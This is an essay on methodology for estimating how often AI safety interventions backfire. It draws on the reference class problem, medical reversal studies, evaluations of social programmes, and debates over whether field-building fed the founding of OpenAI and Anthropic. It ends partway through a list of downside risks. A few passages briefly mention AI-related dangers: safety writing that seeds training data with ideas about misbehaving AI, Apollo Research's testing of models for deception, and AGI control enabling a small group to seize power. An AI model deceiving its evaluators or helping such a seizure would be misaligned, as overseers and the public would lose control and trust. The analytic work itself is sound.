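# Counting AI Safety Interventions That Backfired: How to Choose the Reference Class

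## What is being counted and why the denominator matters

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. People who work on it do research, found organisations, give grants and press for laws. Some critics, several of them sympathetic to the aim, argue that parts of this work made matters worse, for instance by drawing talent and money into building the systems it warned about. They add that today's confident recommendations may fail in the same way.

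The second claim is about how often something happens, so in principle someone could check it by counting. The count is a fraction:

backfire rate = B / N

N is the number of interventions that people once presented as robustly positive. B is the number of those that turned out harmful.

An intervention is a deliberate action to reduce risks from AI, such as a grant, a research programme, a new organisation, a policy or a campaign. Its sign is positive if its overall effect was good compared with some stated alternative, and negative if the effect was bad. An intervention backfires when people expected a positive sign and got a negative one. A grant that achieved nothing wasted money, but it did not backfire. "Robustly positive" means good under a wide range of assumptions, not just one best guess. The reference class is the group of cases used to calculate a frequency, and the denominator,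 N, is the number of cases in it. The class includes interventions that worked, those that made no difference and those whose effect nobody has established.

Suppose everyone agrees that five interventions backfired. If those five were among ten that people had presented as robustly positive, the backfire rate is one half, and a grant-maker should distrust the next confident proposal. If the same five were among five hundred, the rate is one in a hundred.

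### The pessimistic induction

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) makes an argument that rests partly on past reversals. It restates a sequence of essays that Anthony DiGiovanni wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum about what he calls unawareness, meaning that people who want to improve the world as a whole, including the far future, cannot even conceive of many of the consequences that matter. The argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. Second, you have no such reason if your grasp of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our grasp is that coarse for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for the good gives nobody a justification for choosing one action over another, though other values,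 such as honesty or compassion, still can. An earlier essay in the sequence, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), develops the formal model behind the argument.

The track record comes in because the argument would otherwise prove too much. Nobody suspends judgment over whether to eat a sandwich. DiGiovanni allows that in everyday matters we can trust our intuitions, since we understand the mechanisms well and have a long history of success with similar problems. On the largest scale he thinks we have neither, and that the history points the other way. As premises and conclusion, this part of the argument runs roughly as follows:

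1. People trying to do good on a large scale judged their interventions by the considerations they knew about.
2. Repeatedly, they later came upon a consideration that flipped the apparent sign of an intervention, or that revealed a whole new range of consequences large enough to swamp the old ones.
3. People today judge interventions from the same sort of position.
4. So today's judgments probably also leave out considerations of this kind.

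He gives four main examples of flipped signs:

- Early efforts to raise awareness of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) presumably seemed robustly good. They may also have helped bring about the founding of the companies now racing to build it, raised excitement about the technology, and put ideas about misbehaving AI into the text on which developers train their models. If safety is harder to advance than capability, and attracts fewer people, these harms could outweigh the benefit.
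- Telling people that farmed animals are intelligent looks like a good way to reduce factory farming. But some people may respond by swapping meat from the cleverer animals for meat from a larger number of smaller ones, and total suffering then rises.
- Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI looks bad on a purely suffering-focused view, which gives priority to reducing suffering and notes that survivors go on to produce more of it. Yet according to some views about how one's choices bear on those of like-minded agents elsewhere in a very large universe, preventing extinction would reduce suffering overall.
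- Faster technological progress has, historically, been good for people. It looks bad if its main effect now is to speed up AI and shorten the time left for making AI safe. That verdict may flip again, since some economic models suggest that faster AI progress could lower the total risk.

Of these, only awareness-raising was an attempt to make AI safer. Technological progress is indirectly relevant, because AI is what might make it bad. The other two concern animals and extinction from other causes. The extinction case also isn't a backfire, because the verdict changed from bad to good. DiGiovanni briefly mentions one more AI example, US government control of AGI projects, which many people in the field came to view more favorably in 2024 as a way of staying ahead of China. If China was unlikely to build AGI first anyway, the larger effect might be to make it easier for a small group to seize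 power. This example is a change of mind about a proposal, and the harm is a forecast.

He gives no measured effect for any of the examples, and writes only that awareness-raising "might have backfired". That may be enough to show that verdicts are fragile, which is his purpose, because a verdict can be undermined without anyone learning the true answer. It is not enough to calculate the fraction. On a strict reading, his four main examples supply only one, contested candidate for B.

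Some of his examples depend on the comparison in the definition of sign. Suppose a researcher works on project X because it seems slightly better than project Y, and colleagues follow the researcher's example and leave Y. If X later turns out to be slightly worse than Y, the researcher has done harm on balance, even if X itself does only good. Discoveries that merely shrink an intervention's benefits can therefore reverse its sign, and a count limited to disasters would miss these reversals.

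In July 2026, DiGiovanni took questions in a forum thread, *AMA* (2026), where a commenter named Ben challenged the examples. Ben doubted that the early advocates had ever been so sure of their work, or that unawareness explained the reversals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011, and Ben recalled being told at a 2015 conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first AI safety organisations, did net harm for that reason. On this account, people knew of the risk but misjudged its size. DiGiovanni replied that they had been only coarsely aware of it. They knew that attention could do harm, but gave the danger too little weight because they had not worked out the specific ways it would do so. He thinks such cases still support the induction.

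A tally of backfires can count a harmful grant without settling whether its backers overlooked the danger or underrated it. The distinction matters for what one infers from the tally, because better estimates should help if backers usually underrate known risks but will not help much if they usually miss whole categories of risk. Ben's impression is that the basic considerations have changed little since 2016, and that people now discuss more precise versions of them.

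### From a list to a rate

The phrase "pessimistic induction" comes from the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the argument is that scientists have abandoned as false many past theories that made successful predictions, so they will sooner or later abandon today's successful theories too. The argument is against scientific realists, who take a theory's success as a sign that it is at least approximately true.

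Some philosophers have replied that the argument is a fallacy. Peter Lewis's version of the reply concerns base rates, and it applies to interventions almost unchanged. In an invented example, a community considers 1,000 ideas, of which 900 would do harm and 100 would do good. Its vetting passes 90 of the good ideas and 45 of the harmful ones, so a third of the 135 interventions it recommends backfire. A critic could list 45 failures, even though the vetting stopped 855 of the 900 harmful ideas and nearly 99 per cent of the ideas it rejected were harmful.

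How far a donor should trust a recommendation depends on the share of recommended interventions that backfired, B / N, which is 45 in 135. To tell whether a recommendation is any evidence that an idea is good, one must compare that share with the share among rejected ideas. A list of failures contains neither share. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, disputes that the pessimistic induction is a fallacy and argues that realists should challenge its premises instead. For interventions, the premise worth challenging is the one about how often they backfire, which is an empirical matter.

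A single convincing reversal is enough to show that further sign-flipping considerations may exist. DiGiovanni's claim that we have probably missed more of them requires evidence of how often reversals happen. It takes still more evidence to say that a particular recommendation, made with confidence this year, has a one-in-three chance of doing harm. He also contrasts the impartial good with simpler problems, partly because its history of sign-flipping considerations is worse, and comparing those track records requires a fraction for each. He suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people discovered such considerations at different frequencies, to see which methods hold up as the frequency rises, but someone would first have to measure those frequencies.

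In his defence, the unawareness argument also rests on how little anyone understands about the mechanisms that will shape the far future, so it does not depend entirely on a backfire rate. A low rate would probably not reassure him, since he sees no reason, as he put it in *AMA*, why being well calibrated about the near term should carry over to the degree of precision his argument demands. One could also ask why near-term failures should carry over. The likely answer is that failing at the easier problem is a bad sign for the harder one, while succeeding at it is only slightly reassuring. That seems partly right, but it does not help a reader distinguish a field that fails one time in fifty from one that fails half the time, which most people deciding on a grant would like to know.

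Neither side in that exchange cited a count of AI safety interventions that backfired. Three web searches around the debate also found no systematic count, but none was devoted to finding one, and they did not cover preprint servers or the news, so they may have missed one. Researchers in medicine and social policy have done this kind of counting.

### The reference class problem

To fill in N, you have to decide which cases belong in it. This is the reference class problem, an old difficulty in probability theory. John Venn wrote about it in 1866, Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century, and Alan Hájek gave it a modern treatment in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007).

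A life insurer, for example, wants to know the probability that Alice will die within the next twelve months. It can't observe that probability directly, because the year happens only once and Alice will either die or survive. So it looks up people like her and works out what share of them died within a year. To use made-up figures, that share might be 1 in 200 among women her age, 1 in 50 among people with her heart condition, and 1 in 400 among people who run as much as she does. Alice belongs to all three groups, so it isn't clear which figure the insurer should use.

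If the insurer narrows the group to women of Alice's age with her condition who run as much as she does, it may have three such people on file, or only Alice. Roth and Tolbert (2025) describe this trade-off in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. A class whose members must match Alice in every respect is empty, and there are many ways to relax the match to include enough people, each with its own mortality rate. In their formal version, the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. Finite data give averages over groups that are large enough, but in general do not identify one group as the right one. A theory of what causes death might favour one grouping, but the insurer has to check the theory against the same data, and two theories may fit them equally well.

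Hájek divides the reference class problem into two questions. The first is metaphysical and asks for Alice's real probability of dying. He thinks this question dissolves once we accept that every probability is conditional on something, so that Alice can have one probability as a woman of her age and another as a runner without contradiction. He concedes that the second question, which probability she should act on, remains.

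A proposed AI safety organisation in Alice's place is an AI safety intervention, a new charity, and an attempt to influence a technology before it matures, and each of these classes would have its own backfire rate. In *AMA*, one questioner suggested "movements trying to shape transformative technologies" and asked whether a good theory of that class would rescue AI safety from cluelessness; DiGiovanni suspected that it would not. Another thought the effective altruism movement too young to be informative and wanted to go back a thousand years, to examples like the Chinese alchemists who looked for eternal life and found gunpowder. Ben was less impressed by such old examples, because research on how long historical effects persist generally finds weaker effects than people imagine. A narrow class resembles the new organisation but contains few cases, many of them too recent to judge. Going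 back a thousand years adds plenty of cases, but hardly any are much like an AI safety charity.

Roth and Tolbert offer a solution for people who make many predictions. If two statistical models disagree about many patients, those patients form a reference class, and their recorded outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. A hospital with thousands of discharges can run this check. AI safety has far fewer interventions, and people still dispute the outcomes of many of them.

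The remaining option is to choose the class before looking at the outcomes, as planners can when they forecast the cost of a public project from the costs of earlier ones. Otherwise each side picks the class that suits it, an exchange known on some forums as reference class tennis. The claim being tested, that confidence has misled people, also narrows the choice to cases where people were confident. N therefore excludes a project whose backers openly called it a gamble, even if it ended badly, and includes any campaign whose backers called it safe under any plausible assumption, even if nobody has thought about it since.

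## How medicine and social policy count reversals

To count reversals, medical researchers choose a few journals and a span of years, read every article published in them during that time, and then sort the articles. The denominator includes every practice whose test appeared in those journals, whether the practice did well or badly.

Medicine and social policy usually count reversals using randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an older treatment. Chance assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. A medical reversal happens when a trial shows that a practice doctors already use is no better than an earlier or lesser one.

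### Reading the journals

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, went through all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice. The team asked whether each practice was new or already in use, and whether it came out ahead of its comparison. That gave them four types of article and a remainder:

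- In 756 articles a new practice beat the current one ("replacement").
- In 165 a new practice was no better than the current one ("back to the drawing board").
- In 138 an existing practice beat a lesser one ("reaffirmation").
- In 146 an existing practice was no better than a lesser one ("reversal").
- The other 139 were inconclusive.

An overlapping team later described its coding in more detail. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, covered the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They chose these three because they ranked highest among general medical journals on a measure of citations. Starting from 7,036 articles, they worked in four steps:

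1. They kept randomised trials of a clinical practice, including drugs, surgery, screening tests and changes in how hospitals organise care. They dropped trials of purely biological questions, such as what testosterone does to muscle mass. This left 3,017.
2. They dropped 1,373 trials of novel practices, meaning ones that doctors used only inside trials. To call a practice established, they needed a guideline that endorsed it or proof that doctors used it outside research.
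3. They dropped 1,229 trials in which the established practice had a positive or inconclusive result. A positive trial met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it set out to measure. A trial was inconclusive if, for example, stroke patients lived longer but functioned no better. The remaining 415 trials were tentative reversals.
4. For each of the 415 they looked for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the trials on one question. They removed 19 cases in which a review refuted the trial, which left 396 reversals.

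Two of four reviewers independently read each article at every step. If they couldn't resolve a disagreement by discussion, Vinay Prasad, an oncologist and the paper's corresponding author, decided. Four physicians then reviewed every reversal on the list, and Prasad settled any remaining disputes. The final decision on disputed cases therefore belonged to a researcher whose own team had introduced the term "medical reversal" in 2011. Herrera-Perez and colleagues do not report how often the first two readers agreed before discussion, or describe any attempt to hide a trial's result from the people deciding whether the practice was established. Hiding it could matter because someone who has just read that a treatment failed may search harder for proof that doctors had relied on it.

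The systematic reviews were a weaker check than they might seem. They agreed with the trial in 209 of the 396 cases and lacked the data to settle the matter in 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. The team removed a case only if a review refuted it, so all 187 unconfirmed cases stayed on the list. Counting only the confirmed reversals would cut the total by almost half. The team also looked for reviews only of the 415 tentative reversals, not of the 1,229 trials in which an established practice had done well or the result was unclear, so the check could not catch a practice that a single trial had upheld by chance.

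*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same procedure to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. It found 1,542 randomised trials and 68 tentative reversals, of which 64 remained after the removal of four that a review had refuted. The check was weaker here because 41 of the 64 had no review. Haslam and colleagues think they may have missed some reversals because the people who first screened the trials had no medical degrees in oncology, but three practising oncologists, including Prasad, confirmed every case on the list. The median practice had been in use for at least nine years before the trial that counted against it.

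*Evidence Reversal* (Qureshi, 2017), a master's thesis at Western University in Canada, is a further count from outside this group. It covers only randomised trials published in the *New England Journal* from 2000 to 2016. Qureshi and a colleague decided which practices were established from what each trial's authors wrote, and consulted a health care provider when necessary. Qureshi noticed that some authors played down how widely doctors already used a practice, and others exaggerated it.

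### What the denominator does to the rate

A trial of a new practice cannot produce a reversal, because there is no established practice to reverse. Including such trials in N lowers the rate without adding information about established practice. The table gives the rate with and without them. The first row covers articles of any design, and the others cover only randomised trials.

| Journals and years | Reversals | Share of everything on a medical practice | Share of those testing an established practice |
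|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |
| *New England Journal*, 2000–2016 | 331 | 19% of 1,762 | 54% of 611 |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues remark that their 13 per cent reversal rate is slightly higher than the figure from the 2013 single-journal study. Among tests of established practice alone, however, their rate is well below the earlier one. Such tests made up 27 per cent of the articles in the 2013 count and 54 per cent of the trials in the 2019 count. Different journals, different years and the restriction to randomised trials may explain some of this difference, and so may a broad definition of "established".

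The *eLife* reviewers of the 2019 paper raised that worry. They asked whether Herrera-Perez and colleagues had defined reversal too permissively, since some of the practices might never have been in wide use or recommended by any guideline. Herrera-Perez and colleagues granted that their definition covered anything from "some use to near total use". To do better, they would have had to search administrative databases for every practice, which was beyond the project. A looser definition adds cases to N and some of them to B as well, so we can't tell beforehand whether the rate will rise or fall.

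The treatment of inconclusive results matters nearly as much. Qureshi attributes the gap between his 54 per cent and the earlier 40 per cent to classifying every trial as either a reversal or a reaffirmation. The earlier figures support this explanation. Of the 363 articles on established practice in the 2013 count, 146 were reversals, 138 were reaffirmations and 79 were inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive articles gives a reversal rate of 146 in 284, or 51 per cent.

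The wrong denominator can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Haslam and colleagues call their 4 per cent rate small and take it to suggest that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. But 1,047 of the 1,542 trials they counted tested novel practices. Among trials of established practices the rate is 13 per cent, which is still a minority, and neither figure covers untested practices. Researchers are also more likely to test an established practice if they have begun to doubt it, so the rate among tested practices may well exceed the rate among all established practices.

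### "No better" and "harmful"

A reversal in this sense is a weaker finding than a backfire. The rule in step three counts a trial as negative if it found no statistically significant advantage for the practice, which can happen even when the practice is useful.

One of the 396 reversals concerns annual mammograms for women in their forties. British researchers assigned some 161,000 women aged about 40 either to yearly screening or to ordinary care. After nearly eleven years, deaths from breast cancer were 17 per cent lower in the screened group, but chance could have produced the difference, so the trial counts as a reversal. The trial on its own did not show that screening increased deaths. The verdict against screening may still be right, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues also cite a systematic review that puts the chance of serious harm from overdiagnosis at ten times the chance of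 benefit.

Other cases are closer to a backfire. Doctors fitted stroke patients with thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots. In the trial, clots developed in 10 per cent of patients with stockings and 10.5 per cent of those without, but adverse events were more common with the stockings (5 per cent against 1 per cent). A treatment with no benefit and some side effects does net harm, even though it is coded "no better". In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme who also wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those who only recorded their activity on a website lost 5.9 kg. The trackers' effect was negative relative to the website, even though the people wearing them lost weight.

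Qureshi is the only one of these authors who separated harm from the rest. He sorted his 331 reversals by what doctors had believed and what the trial then showed:

- 152 practices were ineffective although doctors had thought them effective.
- 64 were less effective than doctors had believed, or only as good as a comparison they were supposed to beat.
- 63 were harmful although doctors had thought them beneficial.
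- 52 were beneficial although doctors had thought them harmful, useless or inferior.

Only the 63 harmful ones match the definition of a backfire, which is about 10 per cent of the 611 trials, compared with the headline rate of 54 per cent. The last group, where the results were unexpectedly good, is nearly as large.

Even 10 per cent is uncertain, and it may be too low. The *eLife* reviewers commented that trials measure harm poorly, especially harm that appears later or in ordinary use. Harris and Buchbinder, in *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of medical care is ineffective and another 10 per cent harmful. Those are shares of the care patients receive, so common procedures count for more than rare ones. Qureshi's figure is a share of the practices tested in one journal's trials, and each trial counts equally.

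### Counting famous claims

In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research at Stanford, examined the 49 clinical studies published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 that had been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. He then looked for later studies of the same questions that were larger or better controlled.

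Later research contradicted seven of the 45 claims, or 16 per cent, and found a weaker effect for another seven. Qureshi quotes these two figures. Later research supported 20 of the other claims, and the remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. Excluding those 11, because nobody had really tried to overturn them, raises the contradicted share to 21 per cent.

This class is closer than the journal counts to the one the argument about AI safety needs, because it includes only prominent claims of success. An established practice may have spread without anyone making a strong claim for it. Ioannidis said in an interview with Ipaktchian (2012) that many practices that fail in trials entered medicine long ago on thin evidence.

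Selecting claims by citation count can bias the sample, though, because citations keep accumulating after the outcome is known. Some of a claim's thousand citations may come from people arguing about its failure. If so, even a mechanical rule will select failures more readily than quiet successes. A count of AI safety interventions that chose its cases by how often people mention them today would have the same problem, probably worse.

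### Social programmes

*Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects estimates of how many social programmes succeed. Of 90 education programmes tested in trials that the US Institute of Education Sciences commissioned after 2002, about 90 per cent had weak or no positive effects. The same was true of about 75 per cent of employment and training programmes tested in trials commissioned by the US Department of Labor.

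"Weak or no positive effects" covers programmes that helped a little, did nothing or did damage, so neither figure is a backfire rate. 80,000 Hours tentatively guesses that perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of individual projects have negative effects. The closest it has to a count comes from the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that grades types of teaching intervention by pooling the research on each. As of 2017, two of the 31 types with enough evidence had negative effects. Pooling will have hidden some harmful projects inside types that do good on average.

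Eva Vivalt, who founded an organisation that pools trials of development aid, showed how much the result can depend on the definition. In her data, 60 to 70 per cent of individual trial results were statistically insignificant, which makes aid look mostly useless. When she pooled the trials by type of intervention, 70 to 80 per cent of the types had at least one significant positive outcome. She then kept only the outcomes that at least three papers had measured, on the theory that researchers agree on which outcomes matter, and 60 to 70 per cent were again insignificant. All three were quick calculations using the same body of trials.

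The standard example of a social programme that backfired is Scared Straight, which takes teenagers at risk of offending into prisons, where inmates harangue them about life there. A film about it won an Academy Award, and the idea appeals to parents and seems like common sense. *Intuition is not evidence* (Wilson and Juarez, 2015) reports that seven trials randomly assigned teenagers to such a programme or to a control group, and that those who took part were on average 13 per cent more likely to commit crimes in the following months. It cites an estimate that the programme led 6,500 teenagers in New Jersey alone to commit crimes. Nobody is sure why, but the visits may have put at-risk teenagers under one another's influence, or the effort to frighten them may have suggested that crime had some appeal.

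Besides Scared Straight, Wilson and Juarez describe the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which tested a combination of many kinds of help for boys at risk of delinquency. The boys assigned to receive this help committed significantly more crimes than the control group and died five years sooner on average. Their list of failures also includes a debriefing meant to prevent post-traumatic stress, payments to teenage mothers for each day they are not pregnant, and some diversity training.

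Wilson and Juarez picked these cases because they had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often interventions backfire, but they do show how the harm was discovered. Most teenagers who stayed out of trouble after visiting a prison would have looked like successes, and only comparison with a control group showed that more would have stayed out of trouble without the visit. When the US Army introduced a resilience programme, it required all troops to take part and set up no control group, so it lost the chance to find out whether the programme helped, did nothing or did harm.

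### Published trials and complete records

All these counts depend on which trials are published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured how much this matters for nudges, which are small changes to things like letters, forms and reminders, meant to make people more likely to do something, such as claim a benefit. It compared nudge trials from academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for government bodies in the United States.

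In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, about six times the 1.4-point increase in the complete record. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, because a small study usually needs a large effect to reach statistical significance.

The direction of this bias is less clear for medical reversals. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of negative trials are never published, and conclude that their list probably misses some notable reversals. But a leading journal may be more likely to publish a trial that overturns standard practice than one that confirms it.

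Criminal justice research has the same problem, and its trials also mostly test small changes. *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World* (Pyle, 2023) responds to an article in which the legal scholar Megan Stevenson reviewed more than fifty years of randomised trials. She found few programmes with large and lasting benefits, even though striking results are more likely to be published and become well known. Pyle adds that researchers can only randomise what politics, ethics and budgets allow. They can test a summer job scheme or better street lighting, but not the abolition of prisons. To study large reforms, they have to compare whole jurisdictions that differ in many other ways, which gives weaker evidence.

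### What an AI safety count can borrow

Researchers counting AI safety interventions can also set a rule for which cases to include before anyone reads the outcomes. They can require documents for each case, as Herrera-Perez and colleagues did for established practices. To support the argument about misplaced confidence, the documents would have to show how strongly people recommended the intervention. Haslam and colleagues list as a limitation that they could not capture the strength of the original recommendations, so the medical counts can't show whether practices that doctors were sure of failed more or less often than ones they were trying out.

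The 2019 medical project took about 7,000 person-hours to review 7,036 articles, or about an hour each, even though most needed only a quick decision. Reviewing an AI safety intervention would take longer, because no single document contains both the intervention and its result.

The medical method stops working for AI safety interventions that cannot be tested by experiment. A published trial supplies the case, the comparison and the measured difference together, so reviewers mainly have to classify what it reports. Researchers can run experiments on a training method for AI models, but they cannot randomise the founding of an organisation or the publication of an influential book, and neither has a control group. In this respect, these interventions resemble prison abolition more than street lighting. Each verdict would therefore rest on somebody's account of what would otherwise have happened,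 and informed people may disagree about that.

A single verdict also changes the rate more when there are few cases. In the 2019 count, changing the verdict on one trial moves the rate among established practices by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a count of 40 AI safety interventions, it would move the backfire rate by 2.5 points, so the rate could be 5 or 15 per cent depending on how four disputed cases are classified.

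## Building the list of interventions without selecting on outcome

Medical researchers who count reversals hardly need to define a case, because each trial tests one practice and usually appears in one article. AI safety has no such unit, so anyone listing its interventions has to decide what counts as one, and then find interventions without favouring those that went wrong.

### What counts as one intervention

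People can describe the same work as a decision, a programme or a strategy. A decision is one choice on one date, such as approving a grant. A programme is a series of decisions with a shared purpose and usually a shared budget, such as a fellowship that trains new researchers every summer. A strategy is a general approach that many organisations follow, such as field-building (also known as capacity-building), which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem.

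Single decisions are easy to date, but there are far too many of them, and nobody would recommend most of them as interventions, such as which office to rent. They also overlap. If a fellowship does harm, so did the grant that started it, the hiring of its director and the decision to renew it, so one failure is counted three times. A field has only a handful of strategies, and judging each one as a whole lumps its best projects together with its worst. Programmes are usually the most workable unit, since a programme tends to have a name, a starting date, someone who argued for it and some other use for the money.

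The choice can change the rate greatly. In a hypothetical field, three of 20 programmes did harm. People who went through two of the other programmes later founded three companies, all of which also did harm.

| What goes into the count | Backfires | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes only, ignoring the companies | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Programmes only, with the companies' harm charged to the two programmes | 5 | 20 | 25% |
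| Programmes and companies as separate cases | 6 | 23 | 26% |
| Separate cases, with the companies' harm also charged to the two programmes | 8 | 23 | 35% |
| The whole strategy as one case | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0% or 100% |

So the rule for nested cases has to come before the count. One that suits a test of confident recommendations is:

1. Count the thing people recommended, at the size at which they recommended it. If a grant-maker urged donors to fund university groups, the case is the funding of university groups, and the individual groups are not cases.
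2. Treat a later action as its own case if different people chose it, could have declined, and presented it as a way of reducing risk.
3. Never put a case and its own parts into the same rate. Strategies get a separate tally.
4. Follow benefits as far as harms. What people did after leaving a programme enters the verdict on the programme only to the extent that the programme made it more likely, whether it was good or bad.

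Under this rule, a harmful company and the programme that led to it can both count as backfires. This counts the same harm twice, but the count is meant to test recommendations, and it includes each recommendation only once. The list should still record the link between the company and the programme, so that readers can merge the two entries and see how much the backfire rate changes.

### Who answers for the AI companies

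DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest nested case. People worried about the risks of AI helped start all three companies, which compete to build the most capable AI. Asya Bergal argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026) that field-building has been extremely valuable and that more people should do it. She works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

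A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the three companies were, loosely speaking, results of this kind of work. The commenter wasn't sure they should count, but wrote that if they do, field-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

The main reply was that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits as broadly, an argument another commenter credits to Oliver Habryka. The same work also produced a group of people with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, whom others now consult about what to do. That benefit may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Habryka didn't think this settled the matter, and still found it "pretty plausible" that field-building had been strongly negative. The commenter who credited him was more confident, arguing that the companies had not sped AI up by much and that a world without the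 safety movement would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare.

Treating costs and benefits equally is fair, but it doesn't show whether the net effect is positive or negative. That depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the three companies, and how much better prepared anyone is because of the movement. Nobody in the exchange quantified either amount.

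Counting the companies separately makes the problem smaller. Different people founded each company and could have done something else, so what remains is whether they presented it as a way of reducing risk:

- OpenAI qualifies, because its founders described it in 2015 as a safer way to develop AI.
- Anthropic also qualifies. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021, and according to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) they later described the company as a research bet on "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI that should stay near the front without racing ahead.
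- DeepMind is doubtful. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had given talks about the dangers of AGI before the company existed, but his private worry is not enough. If no document from the time presents DeepMind as a way of reducing risk, it is not an intervention. It matters only as a possible result of earlier efforts to spread the worry.

The field-building programmes are then judged separately, and many of them started too late to have contributed to the companies' founding. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, began after all three companies existed. It can still be judged on the staff it has supplied to them, and there is at least some evidence about this. One commenter quoted an analysis of MATS alumni in which 78 per cent were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and 1.4 per cent were working on making AI more capable. Another, writing as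 someone from the programme, put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at eight to one. These figures can't both describe the same thing, but nobody has even this much evidence for field-building as a whole.

MATS also shows why a count has to trace benefits as far downstream as harms. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, went through MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". A critic who counts OpenAI as a harm of field-building therefore has to include Apollo among its benefits.

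Bergal and Habryka disagree less than they seem to about the size of the unit to judge. Bergal thinks it makes sense to judge field-building one intervention at a time, though she guesses that the whole has been very positive, after subtracting large harms such as the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud. Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a project moves people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or into places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. If either is right, a single verdict on field-building would hide the differences a donor most needs to know about.

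### Selecting on the outcome

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they turned out. The standard warning comes from political science, in Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars explaining why some poor countries had grown rich usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions during their countries' fastest growth, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

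Studies that linked labour repression to economic growth had looked only at countries that grew. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (workers could organise and strike freely) to 4 (unions were illegal or under complete state control, or violence against workers was very severe). She compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. In the wider sample, repression explained about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries that repressed workers more grew slightly more slowly on average.

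She also found a less obvious version of the mistake. Among East Asian countries alone, repression explained 56 per cent of the variation. But choosing that region meant choosing high growth, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in that period, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa.

The same two mistakes are easy to make about AI safety. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, traces in *What just happened?* (2026) how safety researchers helped advance AI at those two companies and at Anthropic. Much of his history concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers developed RLHF partly as a step towards supervising more powerful systems. It also helped make chatbots pleasant to use, and Ngo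 calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

Ngo blames the way people justified projects by guessing what would happen without them, because such guesses are loose enough to support nearly anything. One popular argument was that faster progress now would use up the easy gains and prevent a more sudden jump later. This style of reasoning may well explain what happened at these companies, but showing that it leads to harm in general would also require the projects that people defended in the same way and that did no harm. His three companies are also a little like East Asia, because safety work can most easily turn into a better product at a leading AI developer. He writes that he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

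Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* discusses why researchers who study a few cases in depth should worry about selecting on outcome even if they don't care whether their findings generalise. If every case is a failure, it's hard to tell which features of a failure are unusual.

### What lists of failures are good for

In June 2026 Schmied, in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, set out to fill a gap, since he knew of no good list of the downside risks of AI safety as a whole. The eight entries on his list are roughly these:

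- Governance work can backfire through bad regulation, conflict between great powers, or too much or too little concentration of power.
- Activism can turn people against the cause.
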